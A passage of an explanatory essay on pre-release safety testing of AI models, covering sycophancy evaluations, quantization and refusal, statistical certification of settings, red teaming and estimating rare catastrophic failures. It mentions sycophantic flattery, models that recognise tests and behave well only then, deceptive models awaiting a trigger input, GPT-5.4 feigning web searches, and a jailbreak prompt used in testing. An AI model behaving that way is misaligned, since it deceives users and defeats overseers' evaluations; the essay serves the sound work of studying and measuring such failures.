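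OpenAI did later test for sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, gives GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 on an offline evaluation, where lower is better, and GPT-5's main model 0.052. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers were 69% less common with GPT-5 for free users and 75% less common for paying users. Dataconomy's *GPT-5 is now friendlier than before* (2025) reports that when OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer that month, it said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. Outside researchers have also found progress. According to Digital Trends, a study by researchers at City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, had similar findings about a later model.

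OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so a good result on a similar score is weaker evidence than a good result on a held-out test. *GPT-5s Are Alive* raises the worry that such training will eventually produce flattery that people don't notice. The outside studies ease that worry a little, but a model that flattered more skilfully could also do well in them.

The tests still had gaps. In October 2025 OpenAI ran new tests on the August version of GPT-5, covering unhealthy emotional reliance and conversations with people who might be delusional or manic. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the August version kept to the company's policies in 51% of answers on emotional reliance and 27% on possible delusion or mania, compared with 98% and 93% for the version released on October 3. OpenAI had built the tests around cases that its existing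 models handled badly, which exaggerates the improvement. Still, it had released the August version with a good sycophancy score and a serious weakness in a closely related area that it could not yet measure.

These results don't show whether a tester's objection can now stop a launch. OpenAI faced conflicting evidence again in March 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than GPT-5.2 Instant on an offline self-harm test, but online experiments found no increase in undesirable responses. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the company launched the model and promised to keep monitoring it and investigate the discrepancy. The online experiments were more relevant than those for HH because OpenAI was looking for harmful answers and not just approval.

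The offline self-harm score did not recover in the next version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives scores of 0.936 for GPT-5.2 Instant, 0.884 for GPT-5.3 Instant and 0.878 for GPT-5.5 Instant, where higher is better. OpenAI tested the newest model's score for a significant change only against GPT-5.3 Instant, the version then in service, and found none. If a developer compares each candidate only with the previous version, any drop it accepts lowers the standard for the next release.

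## Choosing inference settings by statistical test

A developer can keep its standard from slipping by setting a fixed limit on the failure rate and holding every candidate to it, regardless of how the previous version scored. Statistical methods can test many candidates against such a limit at once, with a known chance of error. These methods are well suited to *inference settings*, the parts of a configuration that a developer can change without retraining the model.

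### How much settings matter

Kadadekar's tests, which showed that text quality is a poor guide to the safety of a quantized model, also show that safety depends heavily on the method of quantization. Two popular formats, AWQ and GPTQ, store a model's numbers in four bits each. In seven of the 11 versions he tested in these formats, the refusal rate fell by at least ten points while quality held up. For example, GPTQ raised the quality score of a small model called Phi-2 by 3 points but cut its refusal rate by 55 points. None of the 22 versions that used four or more bits in a third format, GGUF, showed this pattern, though one of them failed his wider checks.

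An AI model judged all these answers, which is a weakness. A second AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 of them and agreed with the first on about 90%. None of the versions that had looked dangerous looked safe under the second judge's labels. Kadadekar also measured the internal pattern that researchers associate with refusal. It barely changed in any quantized version, including those that refused far less often, so a developer can't use it in place of testing the model's behaviour.

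Quantization can make a model more cautious or less. *Silent Alarm* (2026) cites earlier work in which quantization sometimes strengthened refusal, and moderate four-bit compression sometimes preserved or improved trustworthiness. But quantization can also undo deliberate safety work. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) cites a finding that quantized models can recover up to 83% of the sensitive information that developers had trained them to forget. Developers therefore can't assume that quantization has made a particular version safer or less safe without testing it.

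Changing the reasoning budget can also have unexpected effects. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) tested whether models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer. Accuracy stayed high on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The researchers suspected that these benchmarks were missing some failures, so they built five new tasks and added 15 safety-related tasks from earlier work. On the five new tasks, they counted a decline only if accuracy changed by more than 2% (or the numerical error by more than 0.05) and the confidence intervals did not overlap. They found declines under conditions that the existing benchmarks did not contain. A developer who tested a larger reasoning budget only on those benchmarks could have concluded that more reasoning was harmless.

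*Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection From Tuning to Guarantees* (Farzaneh and Simeone, 2026) explains how to choose, with a statistical guarantee, among settings that directly influence when a model refuses, such as temperature and safety filters.

### Why the best score misleads

The obvious way to choose is to test every setting and keep the one with the fewest failures. Suppose a developer will accept a failure rate of at most 1% and has 20 settings, each of which really fails 2% of the time. It gives each setting 100 separate trials. A given setting gets through them without a failure with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that at least one of the 20 does so is

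1 − (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰)²⁰ ≈ 94%.

The developer will almost always find a setting with a perfect record, even though every setting on the list fails twice as often as the developer allows. If the developer had tested only one such setting, the chance of a perfect record would have been 13%. Large solver portfolios overfit for much the same reason.

Even if one of the 20 settings is good, the developer may well choose a bad one. Suppose the good setting fails only 0.5% of the time. If the developer picks at random among the settings with the best record, it will choose the good one only about 22% of the time, because on average two or three of the bad settings will also have perfect records.

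The same thing happens with real data. Farzaneh and Simeone had 256 possible settings for a program that divides radio capacity among mobile users, and they wanted an average delay of at most 10 milliseconds. They split their data at random 100 times, each time using one part to choose a setting and the other to measure its delay. The setting with the best score on the first part exceeded the limit on the second in 66% of the runs. When they used the statistical procedure described next, the chosen setting never exceeded the limit.

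### Learn-then-test, step by step

The procedure comes from *Learn then Test* (2021). It is named for training the model on one set of data and then testing the settings on a separate set.

Before looking at the test data, the developer fixes a list of K candidate settings, λ₁ to λ_K, and a *loss*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad an outcome is. For a chatbot, the loss might be 1 if an answer is harmful and 0 if it is not. The developer also fixes a risk limit α, the highest average loss it will accept, and an error probability δ, the highest chance it will accept of certifying one or more settings that exceed that limit. In the running example, K is 20, α is 1% and δ is 5%.

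The *risk* of a setting λ is its average loss over all the inputs it will meet in use:

R(λ) = E[L_λ(Z)],

where Z is a randomly chosen input. Nobody can observe this directly, so the developer runs each setting on n test inputs and calculates its average loss there, R̂(λ).

The developer then presumes that each setting is unsafe, meaning that R(λ) > α, and measures how strongly the results count against that presumption. The measure is a *p-value*. If the setting really is unsafe, the probability of getting a p-value of u or less is at most u, for any u between 0 and 1. An unsafe setting will therefore have a p-value of 0.05 or less at most one time in twenty. For any loss between 0 and 1, one valid formula is

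p = exp(−2n(α − R̂(λ))²)

when the measured average is below the limit, and p = 1 otherwise. When every trial is simply a pass or a failure, an exact calculation is much more sensitive. The p-value is then the probability that a setting with a failure rate of exactly α would have as few failures as the developer saw. If there were s failures in n trials, this is

p = Σ C(n, i) αⁱ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to s,

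where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i trials out of n. With no failures at all, it is just (1 − α)ⁿ.

Testing many settings creates many chances of a false pass. If all 20 settings were unsafe and the developer certified every one with a p-value of at most 5%, it could certify at least one of them 64% of the time. The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which is to certify a setting only if

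p ≤ δ/K.

With K = 20 settings and an overall error of δ = 5%, a setting passes only if its p-value is at most δ/K = 0.25%. The chance of passing any one unsafe setting is then at most δ/K, and there are at most K unsafe settings, so the chance of passing at least one of them is at most δ. This holds even if the settings' failures are correlated, so the developer can test them all on the same inputs.

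The settings that pass make up the certified set. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting in it has a risk of α or less. Because this guarantee holds for all of them at once, the developer can choose the fastest, cheapest or most capable one, even using the test data to decide. If the set is empty, the developer uses the fallback.

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that the guarantee holds regardless of how good the original model is or what distribution the data follow. However, the guarantee requires the test inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive in use.

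Farzaneh and Simeone worked through an example with 12 versions of a program that sorts pictures of clothes. They allowed an error rate of up to 20% and set δ to 20%, so each p-value had to be below about 0.017. On 10,000 test images, the four simplest versions misclassified about 30%, and the next four just over 20%. The last four misclassified about 16%, with p-values below one in a trillion. Those four formed the certified set, and they chose the one with the fewest errors.

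A developer who simply took the version with the lowest error rate would have chosen the same one. The two methods agree whenever any version passes, because the version with the fewest errors also has the smallest p-value. Over 100 repetitions, however, the version with the lowest error rate exceeded the limit 53% of the time, while the version chosen by learn-then-test did so 3% of the time. The repetitions must have differed from the worked run, probably by using less data, since the best versions in the worked run were well inside the limit. All of the protection came from runs in which no version passed and the procedure chose nothing. A developer who overrides an empty result because it needs to ship something loses most of this protection.

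### What certification costs

If a single candidate has no failures, the developer can certify it once 0.99ⁿ falls to 5% or less, which takes 299 trials. With 20 candidates and a Bonferroni correction, 0.99ⁿ has to fall to 0.25% or less, which takes 597 trials per candidate, or 11,940 in all. In general, each of K candidates needs ln(K/δ) / −ln(1 − α) trials, rounded up.

| Candidates | Risk limit | Chance of error | Clean trials per candidate | Trials in all |
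|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 299 | 299 |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 597 | 11,940 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 5% | 986 | 986,000 |
| 20 | 1% | 0.05% | 1,055 | 21,100 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5% | 5,989 | 119,780 |

Making the chance of error a hundred times smaller requires less than twice as many trials, but making the risk limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many. A developer can therefore be very sure that a setting meets a loose limit with relatively few trials, but may be unable to show that it meets a strict one. For a failure rate of 0.01%, the figure for model B in the opening example, each of 20 settings would need about 60,000 trials without a failure. Some failures are too rare to sample at all.

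The choice of p-value formula also affects how many trials are needed. A single candidate would need 299 clean trials with the exact formula and 14,979 with the general one. Both give a valid guarantee, but the general formula does not use the fact that each trial either passes or fails.

These are the fewest trials that can work, and using so few rejects many safe settings. A setting with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, completes 597 trials without a failure only 55% of the time. At 0.5%, half the limit, the chance falls to 5%. The developer can instead plan more trials and allow some failures. With one candidate, for instance, it can allow one failure in 473 trials. But it has to set the number of trials beforehand, because adding trials after an unwelcome result gives an unsafe setting another chance to pass.

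The correction solves the problem of the misleading best score. If all 20 settings fail 2% of the time, the chance that any of them completes 597 trials without a failure is less than one in 8,000. Adding candidates cannot raise the risk of a false pass above δ, although each one makes it slightly harder for safe settings to pass.

### Testing in a fixed order

A developer who already has some idea which settings are safe can avoid dividing δ among them. In *fixed-sequence testing*, the developer lists the settings from most to least likely to be safe and tests them in that order, each at the full 5%. The developer stops at the first setting that fails and certifies only those before it. A false pass can occur only if the first unsafe setting on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. Each setting needs 299 clean trials instead of 597, and the developer doesn't have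 to test any settings after the first failure.

The developer has to choose the order of testing without using the test data. A poor order doesn't weaken the guarantee, but it may leave no settings certified. Even a natural order, such as testing quantized models from highest precision to lowest, can be a poor one. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal rate of the smallest Llama model fell by 68 points in a four-bit GPTQ version but by only 14 in a three-bit GGUF version. If a developer ordered these by number of bits, testing would probably stop at the GPTQ version and never reach the GGUF one.

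Chance can also stop the sequence early. If each setting gets 299 trials and no failures are allowed, a setting that fails 0.1% of trials has a 74% chance of passing, and five such settings in a row have about a 22% chance of all passing. The method therefore works best with more than the minimum number of trials, so that one unlucky failure doesn't end the sequence.

*Pareto testing* extends this to several goals. Suppose a developer wants few harmful answers, few invented facts and a low running cost, with firm limits on the first two. It divides its data into two parts. On the first part, it estimates how each setting does on all three goals and drops any that another setting matches or beats on all of them. It ranks the remaining settings from most to least likely to meet both limits. It then tests them in that order on the second part, stopping at the first failure, and can choose the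 cheapest setting that passed.

A setting passes only if its p-values for harmful answers and invented facts are both small enough, so the developer uses the larger of the two. No further correction is needed, because a setting that breaks either limit would have to pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5% of the time.

Farzaneh and Simeone show why a developer needs to test all the limits it cares about. Their radio program served two classes of user, each with a limit on delay. When they tested only the first limit, the chosen setting broke the second in 83% of runs, and when they tested only the second, it broke the first in 87%. Pareto testing kept both delays under control.

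### Testing as results come in

A developer may not want to fix the number of trials in advance, especially if each one is expensive or dangerous. It can then use an *e-value* instead of a p-value. An e-value is a score that is never negative and that averages at most 1 if the setting is unsafe. It resembles the money of a gambler who bets repeatedly that the setting is safe, at odds that give no expected profit if it isn't. The gambler starts with 1, and each trial multiplies that money by

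1 + μ(α − L),

where L is the loss in that trial and μ is the size of the bet. With a limit of 1% and μ = 0.5, a clean trial multiplies the money by 1.005 and a failure multiplies it by 0.505. If the setting is unsafe, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, however long the betting goes on. With an error probability of 5%, the developer can therefore certify a single setting as soon as the money reaches 20. With 20 settings and a Bonferroni correction, the target is 400.

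In this example, reaching 20 takes 601 clean trials, about twice as many as the fixed plan required, but one failure doesn't end the test. A failure roughly halves the gambler's money, and about 137 more clean trials restore it. A larger bet reaches 20 in fewer trials if none fail, but loses more when one does.

The developer can also use the results so far to decide which setting to try next. Farzaneh and Simeone simulated this with 20 versions of the radio program, testing one version per round. In about three-quarters of the rounds, they tested the uncertified version with the strongest evidence in its favour, and in the rest they chose at random. After about 335 rounds, they had certified half as many good versions as purely random testing did in 2,000.

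Part of the motivation for the method comes from robots and self-driving cars, where a real-world test can hurt someone. Adaptive testing helps there because it needs fewer trials and gives most of them to the settings that look safest. It doesn't make the first trial of a dangerous setting any safer, though, so a developer would still need to isolate candidates that could do irreparable harm in a single trial.

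### AI graders and human labels

Someone also has to decide whether each answer was harmful. Paying people to read 11,940 answers is expensive, so developers often have another AI model grade them. If that model makes systematic errors, a large number of grades will give a precise but wrong estimate of how often the answers are harmful.

*Prediction-powered inference* combines many AI grades with a few human ones. The corrected estimate is the average AI grade over a large sample, plus the average difference between the human and AI grades on a small sample that has both. Suppose an AI grader marks 2% of 10,000 answers as harmful. On 500 other answers, people mark 3% as harmful and the AI grader marks 1.8%. The corrected estimate is 2 + (3 − 1.8), or 3.2%. On average, this gives the rate people would have found by grading every answer, even if the AI grader is biased. The estimate is more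 precise than one based on the human grades alone if the AI grader is accurate, but it can be less precise if the grader is erratic.

*Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) deals with this by learning how far to rely on the AI grader as human grades come in. The paper uses this method to find the most heavily compressed version of a language model that still answers trivia questions nearly as well as the original. With accurate versions of Llama 3.3 as the grader, the method did better than both human grades alone and a method that relied fully on the AI grader. With a heavily compressed version of the same grader, it did about as well as human grades alone, so its settings affect how useful the grader is.

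Farzaneh and Simeone report a much larger gain in a simulation with the radio program. With 80 correct labels, adding automated grades let them certify 94% of the good settings, up from 59% without them. But they built the automated grader from the correct answers, adding a small constant bias for each setting, so its errors were unusually convenient. A real AI grader may judge most answers correctly but misjudge the subtle harms that matter most.

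The correction also relies on the human grades being correct. If people and the AI grader both miss a hidden flaw in a piece of code, their grades match and the correction doesn't account for the flaw. Such correlated failures are likely when developers have trained the grader on human judgments.

### Choosing a short prompt

Farzaneh and Simeone describe an experiment that used these methods to choose a prompt for a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, which had to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A larger Llama model had written 100 instructions. The aim was to find the shortest one that kept the error rate to 20% or less, because developers often pay for each word a model reads.

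The researchers used 1,000 reviews to narrow down and arrange the prompts, another 1,000 to test them and a third 1,000 to evaluate the result. They also used GPT-4 Turbo to compare pairs of prompts and judge which was more likely to produce correct answers. From the first set of reviews and these comparisons, they built a branching diagram that ran from the prompts they expected to be most reliable to the least. They tested prompts along the branches, and when one failed, they dropped everything below it. Over 100 random divisions of the data, this method consistently led to shorter prompts than either basic learn-then-test or Pareto testing. Inaccurate comparisons from GPT-4 Turbo would have made the search less efficient but would not have invalidated the guarantee.

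But that guarantee was weaker than the one described so far. It limited the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of certified prompts that are unreliable, to 10%. Suppose a procedure always certifies ten prompts, of which only the shortest is unreliable. Its false discovery rate is 10%, yet a developer who picks the shortest certified prompt will always choose the unreliable one. The example is extreme, but the researchers did pick the shortest certified prompt, and they expected shorter prompts to be less reliable.

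This hardly matters for film reviews. But where a bad choice could cause serious harm, a developer should use the stricter guarantee, which covers every setting in the certified set. A developer who will use only one setting gains little from a long list of mostly safe ones, because the most useful settings may also be the most dangerous.

The procedure limits the risk only of settings it certifies, so a developer needs separate evidence that the fallback used when none passes is tolerable. In a similar experiment, *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* fell back on the longest prompt if none passed. That prompt may well be the most reliable one available, but in that case it has failed the test along with the others.

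### Outside the guarantee

An error probability of 5% means that the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe candidate, not that a given certified set has a 95% chance of being safe. If every candidate is unsafe, the procedure will return an empty set at least 95% of the time, but anything it does certify will be unsafe. The 5% limit applies to each use separately, so a company that uses the procedure for 20 releases, with fresh data each time, could have up to a 64% chance of at least one false certification. If engineers adjust a prompt after seeing its results and test it again on the same data, the guarantee no longer holds.

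The inputs may also change after release. Suppose a setting gives harmful answers to 0.5% of ordinary requests and 10% of hostile ones, and 2% of the test requests are hostile. Its overall failure rate in testing is about 0.7%, which is within a limit of 1%. If hostile requests later make up 10% of the traffic, the rate rises to about 1.5%, even though the setting is the same. Farzaneh and Simeone list such shifts among the open problems.

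A developer can reduce this danger by testing ordinary and hostile conditions separately and setting a limit for each. *Q-resafe* (2025) tested quantized copies of a Llama 2 chat model with an ordinary system prompt, then with one that told the model it was no longer an AI language model and must always carry out users' instructions. The results of such tests still apply only to the attacks that the testers thought of.

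The guarantee covers only what the loss measures. A set certified with the tests OpenAI had in April 2025 could easily have included the sycophantic GPT-4o update. A loss that counts failures also treats a rude answer and a catastrophe alike. The developer can weight failures by severity, but losses must lie between 0 and 1. If the worst outcome counts as 1, an outcome a ten-thousandth as bad counts as 0.0001. The risk limit then has to be correspondingly small, and certification requires a very large number of test cases.

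Another option is to limit a percentile instead of the average. When Farzaneh and Simeone controlled the average delay in their radio program, more than a tenth of the packets still took longer than 10 milliseconds. When they required at least 90% of packets to arrive within that time, the resulting setting had far fewer long delays. Limiting a percentile suits harms that grow gradually, like waiting. But a limit on the 90th percentile does not bound the worst tenth of outcomes, which is where a catastrophe would be.

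Finally, the statistical test is valid only if the model behaves in trials as it would in use. If a model can recognise a test and behaves well only then, its trials don't show how it behaves in use, and running more of them will only make the developer more confident in a false conclusion. Choosing among many settings offers little protection, because all 20 candidates run the same trained model. If the model has learned to recognise tests, it may well do so under every setting, and all 20 could be included in the certified set.

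## The cost of finding rare, severe failures

A developer needs about three million random trials of each candidate for a 95% chance of catching a disastrous failure that occurs on one input in a million. A model with such a failure will fail about a thousand times if it handles a billion requests. Random testing is too slow for failures this rare, so developers search where they expect to find them. That can be much faster, provided they search in the right places and the search itself does no damage.

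### Learning with catastrophes

In 2016 Paul Christiano described a high-stakes problem that he called *learning with catastrophes*. A catastrophe is an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once. An AI system acts in a series of episodes, each of which earns a reward between 0 and 1 and leaves a record of what the system observed and did. A training method fails if even one real episode contains a catastrophe, so Christiano scores a method on the probability of a catastrophe and on the total reward if there isn't one.

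The designers have a judge who can look at any record and tell whether it is catastrophic. The judge has no time to review decisions during real episodes but can review invented episodes beforehand. In principle, the designers could run the system in every possible situation, add each catastrophe to the training data with a reward of −1, and repeat until none remained. This process is certain to end if the system learns competently, but there are far too many situations to search.

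In practice, the search for failures is a form of *adversarial training*. An adversary, which can be another AI system or a team of people (a *red team*), plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. Each catastrophe it provokes becomes training data. The system faces a real episode only after the adversary has failed a set number of times in a row.

Christiano assumed that some way of behaving is never catastrophic, whatever the environment does. This assumption would be implausible if the judge looked only at outcomes, because some accidents happen regardless of what the system does. He wanted the judge to object only when the system made a terrible decision in plausible circumstances. But a powerful system could propose something disastrous that looks harmless to a person, so he thought the judge of such a system would have to be a team of people and AI systems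 that was more capable than the system being trained.

### A bandit with catastrophic arms

*Online Learning 2*, a blog post about an idea from the researcher Jessica Taylor, applies this approach to choosing among candidates. It treats the choice as a *bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A learner wants to find a good arm among several in few pulls, without knowing in advance what each pays. Here each arm is a candidate, and pulling it means running the candidate on one input.

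Candidate i earns a *reward* R(x, i) of at most b on input x, and carries a *risk* C(x, i) of catastrophe. The *risk tolerance* τ is a very small number that sets the exchange rate between them, so that the overall payoff is

M(x, i) = R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ.

If τ is one in a million, a guaranteed catastrophe cancels a million units of reward. In the *exploration phase*, the learner can safely run and observe dangerous candidates because the situations are simulated or people read the proposed actions without carrying them out. In the *deployment phase*, it uses one candidate on real inputs, and that candidate must almost never cause a catastrophe. The goal is to choose, with probability at least 1 − δ, a candidate whose average payoff is within ε of the best.

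The ordinary approach is to draw exploration inputs from p, the distribution of inputs in real use. The number of trials then grows with the square of the range of possible payoffs, which runs from b down to −1/τ. For K candidates, it is of the order of

K(b + 1/τ)² ln(1/δ)/ε².

Making the tolerance τ ten times stricter multiplies the bound by about a hundred. Running each candidate until it has a long enough clean record would take fewer trials, but the number would still grow in proportion to 1/τ.

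Taylor's idea is to draw some of the inputs from a guess about where the catastrophes are. For each candidate, let qᵢ be the distribution of inputs given that a catastrophe occurs. Nobody knows qᵢ, so the learner uses a guess, q̂ᵢ. When it draws an input x′ from the guess, it multiplies the risk by p(x′)/q̂ᵢ(x′) to correct for having chosen a dangerous input on purpose. It also caps the penalty. Each trial then has the payoff

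R(x, i) − min(a(b + ε), p(x′)C(x′, i)/(q̂ᵢ(x′)τ)),

where x comes from p and a is a number that measures how bad the guess may be.

The cap doesn't change which candidates are acceptable. The post assumes that at least one candidate is completely safe, and that candidate's payoff is at least zero. Any candidate with an average penalty above b + ε scores below −ε and is out of the running, so the learner has no need to find out how far above. For the remaining candidates, a good enough guess ensures that no single penalty reaches the cap. The payoffs now lie between b and −a(b + ε), and the number of trials is of the order of

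K(b + a(b + ε))² ln(1/δ)/ε².

The tolerance τ does not appear in the new bound. With 20 candidates, b = 1, ε = 0.1, δ = 5%, τ = one in a million and a = 100, the ordinary bound is about 6 quadrillion trials and the new one is about 74 million, ignoring constants.

That is still a lot of trials. One commenter suspected that the number depends on a² because the proof doesn't use the fact that the target probability of catastrophe is zero. Someone who had worked on the proof agreed that this dependence was "almost certainly unnecessary" and sketched a way to reduce it. If the number of trials grew in proportion to a instead, roughly a hundredth as many would be needed here.

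A simpler calculation shows why sampling from the guess takes fewer tests. Suppose a candidate always fails on certain inputs, and at least one in a hundred draws from the guess is such an input. Then 299 draws give a 95% chance of finding a failure, whether those inputs turn up once in a million real requests or once in a billion.

### A grain of truth

The result depends on the guess containing what *Online Learning 2* calls a grain of truth, which means that q̂ᵢ(x) must be at least qᵢ(x)/a for every input and every candidate. The guess can underestimate the probability of a dangerous input by up to a factor of a, but it can't assign zero probability to any of them.

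If it does leave some out, the method can fail completely without any sign of trouble. Suppose a candidate's only catastrophic inputs are of a kind that the red team never considered. No draw finds a failure, so the estimated risk is exactly zero however many draws the developer makes. Choosing among candidates can make this worse. If half the candidates have a familiar fault, 1% have an unfamiliar one and the rest are safe, a perfect search for familiar faults rejects every candidate that has one. Of the candidates it accepts, 2% are unsafe, twice the original share with unfamiliar faults. A developer who keeps producing candidates until one passes also has a 2% chance of accepting an unsafe one.

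The post concedes that meeting this condition for all candidates and inputs "may be very difficult". A model that hides its aims would make it even harder. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives the example of a model that waits for an input it expects to see in real use but that the red team can't produce however long it searches, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that nobody has solved yet.

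### Estimating failures that nobody has found

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without having to find one. A red team that never finds a catastrophic input still had some probability of finding one, and it might be possible to estimate that probability from the structure of the network. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only if it is extreme in 20 respects at once, and the network contains 20 features that each produce one of those extremes and are active on 1% of inputs. If the features are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is far too small to measure by sampling.

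Even a rough estimate of this kind could expose a deceptive model. Such a model might mistake a test for real use so rarely that nobody sees it happen. But it would still be much more likely to cause a catastrophe than an honest model, which would do so only by accident.

Features are often not independent. The Center's own counterexample is a network that computes the same complicated yes-or-no answer twice and checks whether the two results match. The results always match, but a method that treats them as independent coin flips puts the probability of a match at 50%.

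In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested the Center's approach on three tiny language models with one, two and four layers. The rare event was a model ranking a particular word or word fragment as the most likely continuation of a random input. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs through each model to learn the true probabilities, and picked outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs, so few that random sampling would probably miss even the most common of these outputs.

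They compared methods that extrapolate from the network's internal activity with *importance sampling*, the correction that Taylor's learner uses. Suppose dangerous inputs make up one in a million real requests but one in a hundred test inputs. Each failure in testing then counts as a ten-thousandth of a failure, so three failures in 1,000 tests give an estimated failure rate of three in ten million. Both approaches beat random sampling, and importance sampling did best, but its estimate is zero if the tests find no failures.

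Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied these false zeros on similar small models in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. Their method divides a rare event into stages, each much more likely than the whole, and searches the model's internal activity instead of possible inputs. It produced fewer zeros. When they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, it beat the best earlier method based on internal activity in the one- and four-layer models and nearly tied with it in the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the earlier method could do better because it tended to overestimate. An estimate that is usually somewhat too high may be more useful to a developer worried about catastrophes. Wu and Hilton's scoring formula, p/q − ln(p/q) − 1 for a true probability p and an estimate q, already treats underestimates more harshly, with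 a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

The Alignment Research Center's later work has been more successful. According to its *Competing with sampling*, it reorganised its research in 2025 around outperforming random sampling. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, without running the network on any particular input, it has outperformed sampling for wide networks of a simple type and demonstrated that it can estimate low probabilities. But these networks had random weights instead of trained ones, so they lacked the structure that would matter in a model that training had made deceptive.

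### Forecasting from small tests

Researchers working with larger models have mostly relied on observing their behaviour. A model that samples its words at random can refuse a harmful request many times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around their safety training. They first took one answer to each request, with the model always choosing the most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 random answers.

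| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one answer each | Requests with at least one harmful answer, 10,000 samples each |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Two models that tied on the first measure were ten percentage points apart on the second. Their ranking also depended on the number of samples. The Llama model looked safer than Qwen at first but less safe after 1,000 samples. A developer choosing between them based on a few answers per request could easily pick the wrong one.

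To avoid taking 10,000 samples every time, Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, then used importance sampling to correct for the alteration. They matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's internals and involves building a deliberately unsafe version of the candidate. That is acceptable for a model that only writes text for researchers to read, but much less so for a capable agent. Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the probability for another.

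In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use a small set of requests to predict how bad the worst of many requests would be. For each request in the set, they estimated the probability p that the model would produce the unwanted behaviour, and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Under fairly general conditions, the highest score among n requests should rise linearly with the logarithm of n. They fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it to larger values of n.

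Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% came within a factor of ten. Across all the sizes tried, 72% of forecasts for the worst request were that close, but the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The largest forecasts covered only about a thousand times as many requests as the test set, and the requests always came from the same source as those in the test, whereas people who attack a model change their requests when the old ones stop working.

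In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of extreme answers without access to a model's internals. They generate prompts from another model's vocabulary, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, make variations on them, and repeat. If a tenth of the prompts are kept at each of three stages and a fifth of the final set produces answers past the danger threshold, the probability is 0.1³ × 0.2, or two in 10,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce wastefully long answers. The estimates varied a great deal depending on which model supplied the vocabulary, and the researchers warn that they are not rates in real use.

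Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) addressed that last problem in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* by testing on real conversations. They took conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, predicted and actual rates were closely correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's. They did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by half or more.

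The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error to differences between the test environment and the real one. An error that large is tolerable for a minor deception, but in the opening example, a tenfold error was enough to change whether the company should release model B at all.

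Using real conversations also made the test hard to recognise. An AI judge classified at least 98.9% of conventional test transcripts as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations, and the rate for simulated conversations was close to that for real ones. The method can still miss very rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and his colleagues suggest including more of the conversations likely to go wrong and correcting for it afterwards, but the developer then again needs a good guess about which conversations those are.

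### Which candidate to check first

When a thorough check is expensive, a developer also has to decide which candidate to check first. The economist Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in 1979. A searcher faces several closed boxes. Each holds a prize of unknown value X, drawn from a known distribution, and costs c to open. The searcher can open any number of boxes in any order, and keeps the best prize. Weitzman gives each box a *reservation value* z, which solves

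c = E[max(X − z, 0)].

A searcher who already had a prize worth z would gain nothing on average by opening the box. The best strategy is to open the boxes in descending order of z and stop when the best prize so far is worth at least the next box's z.

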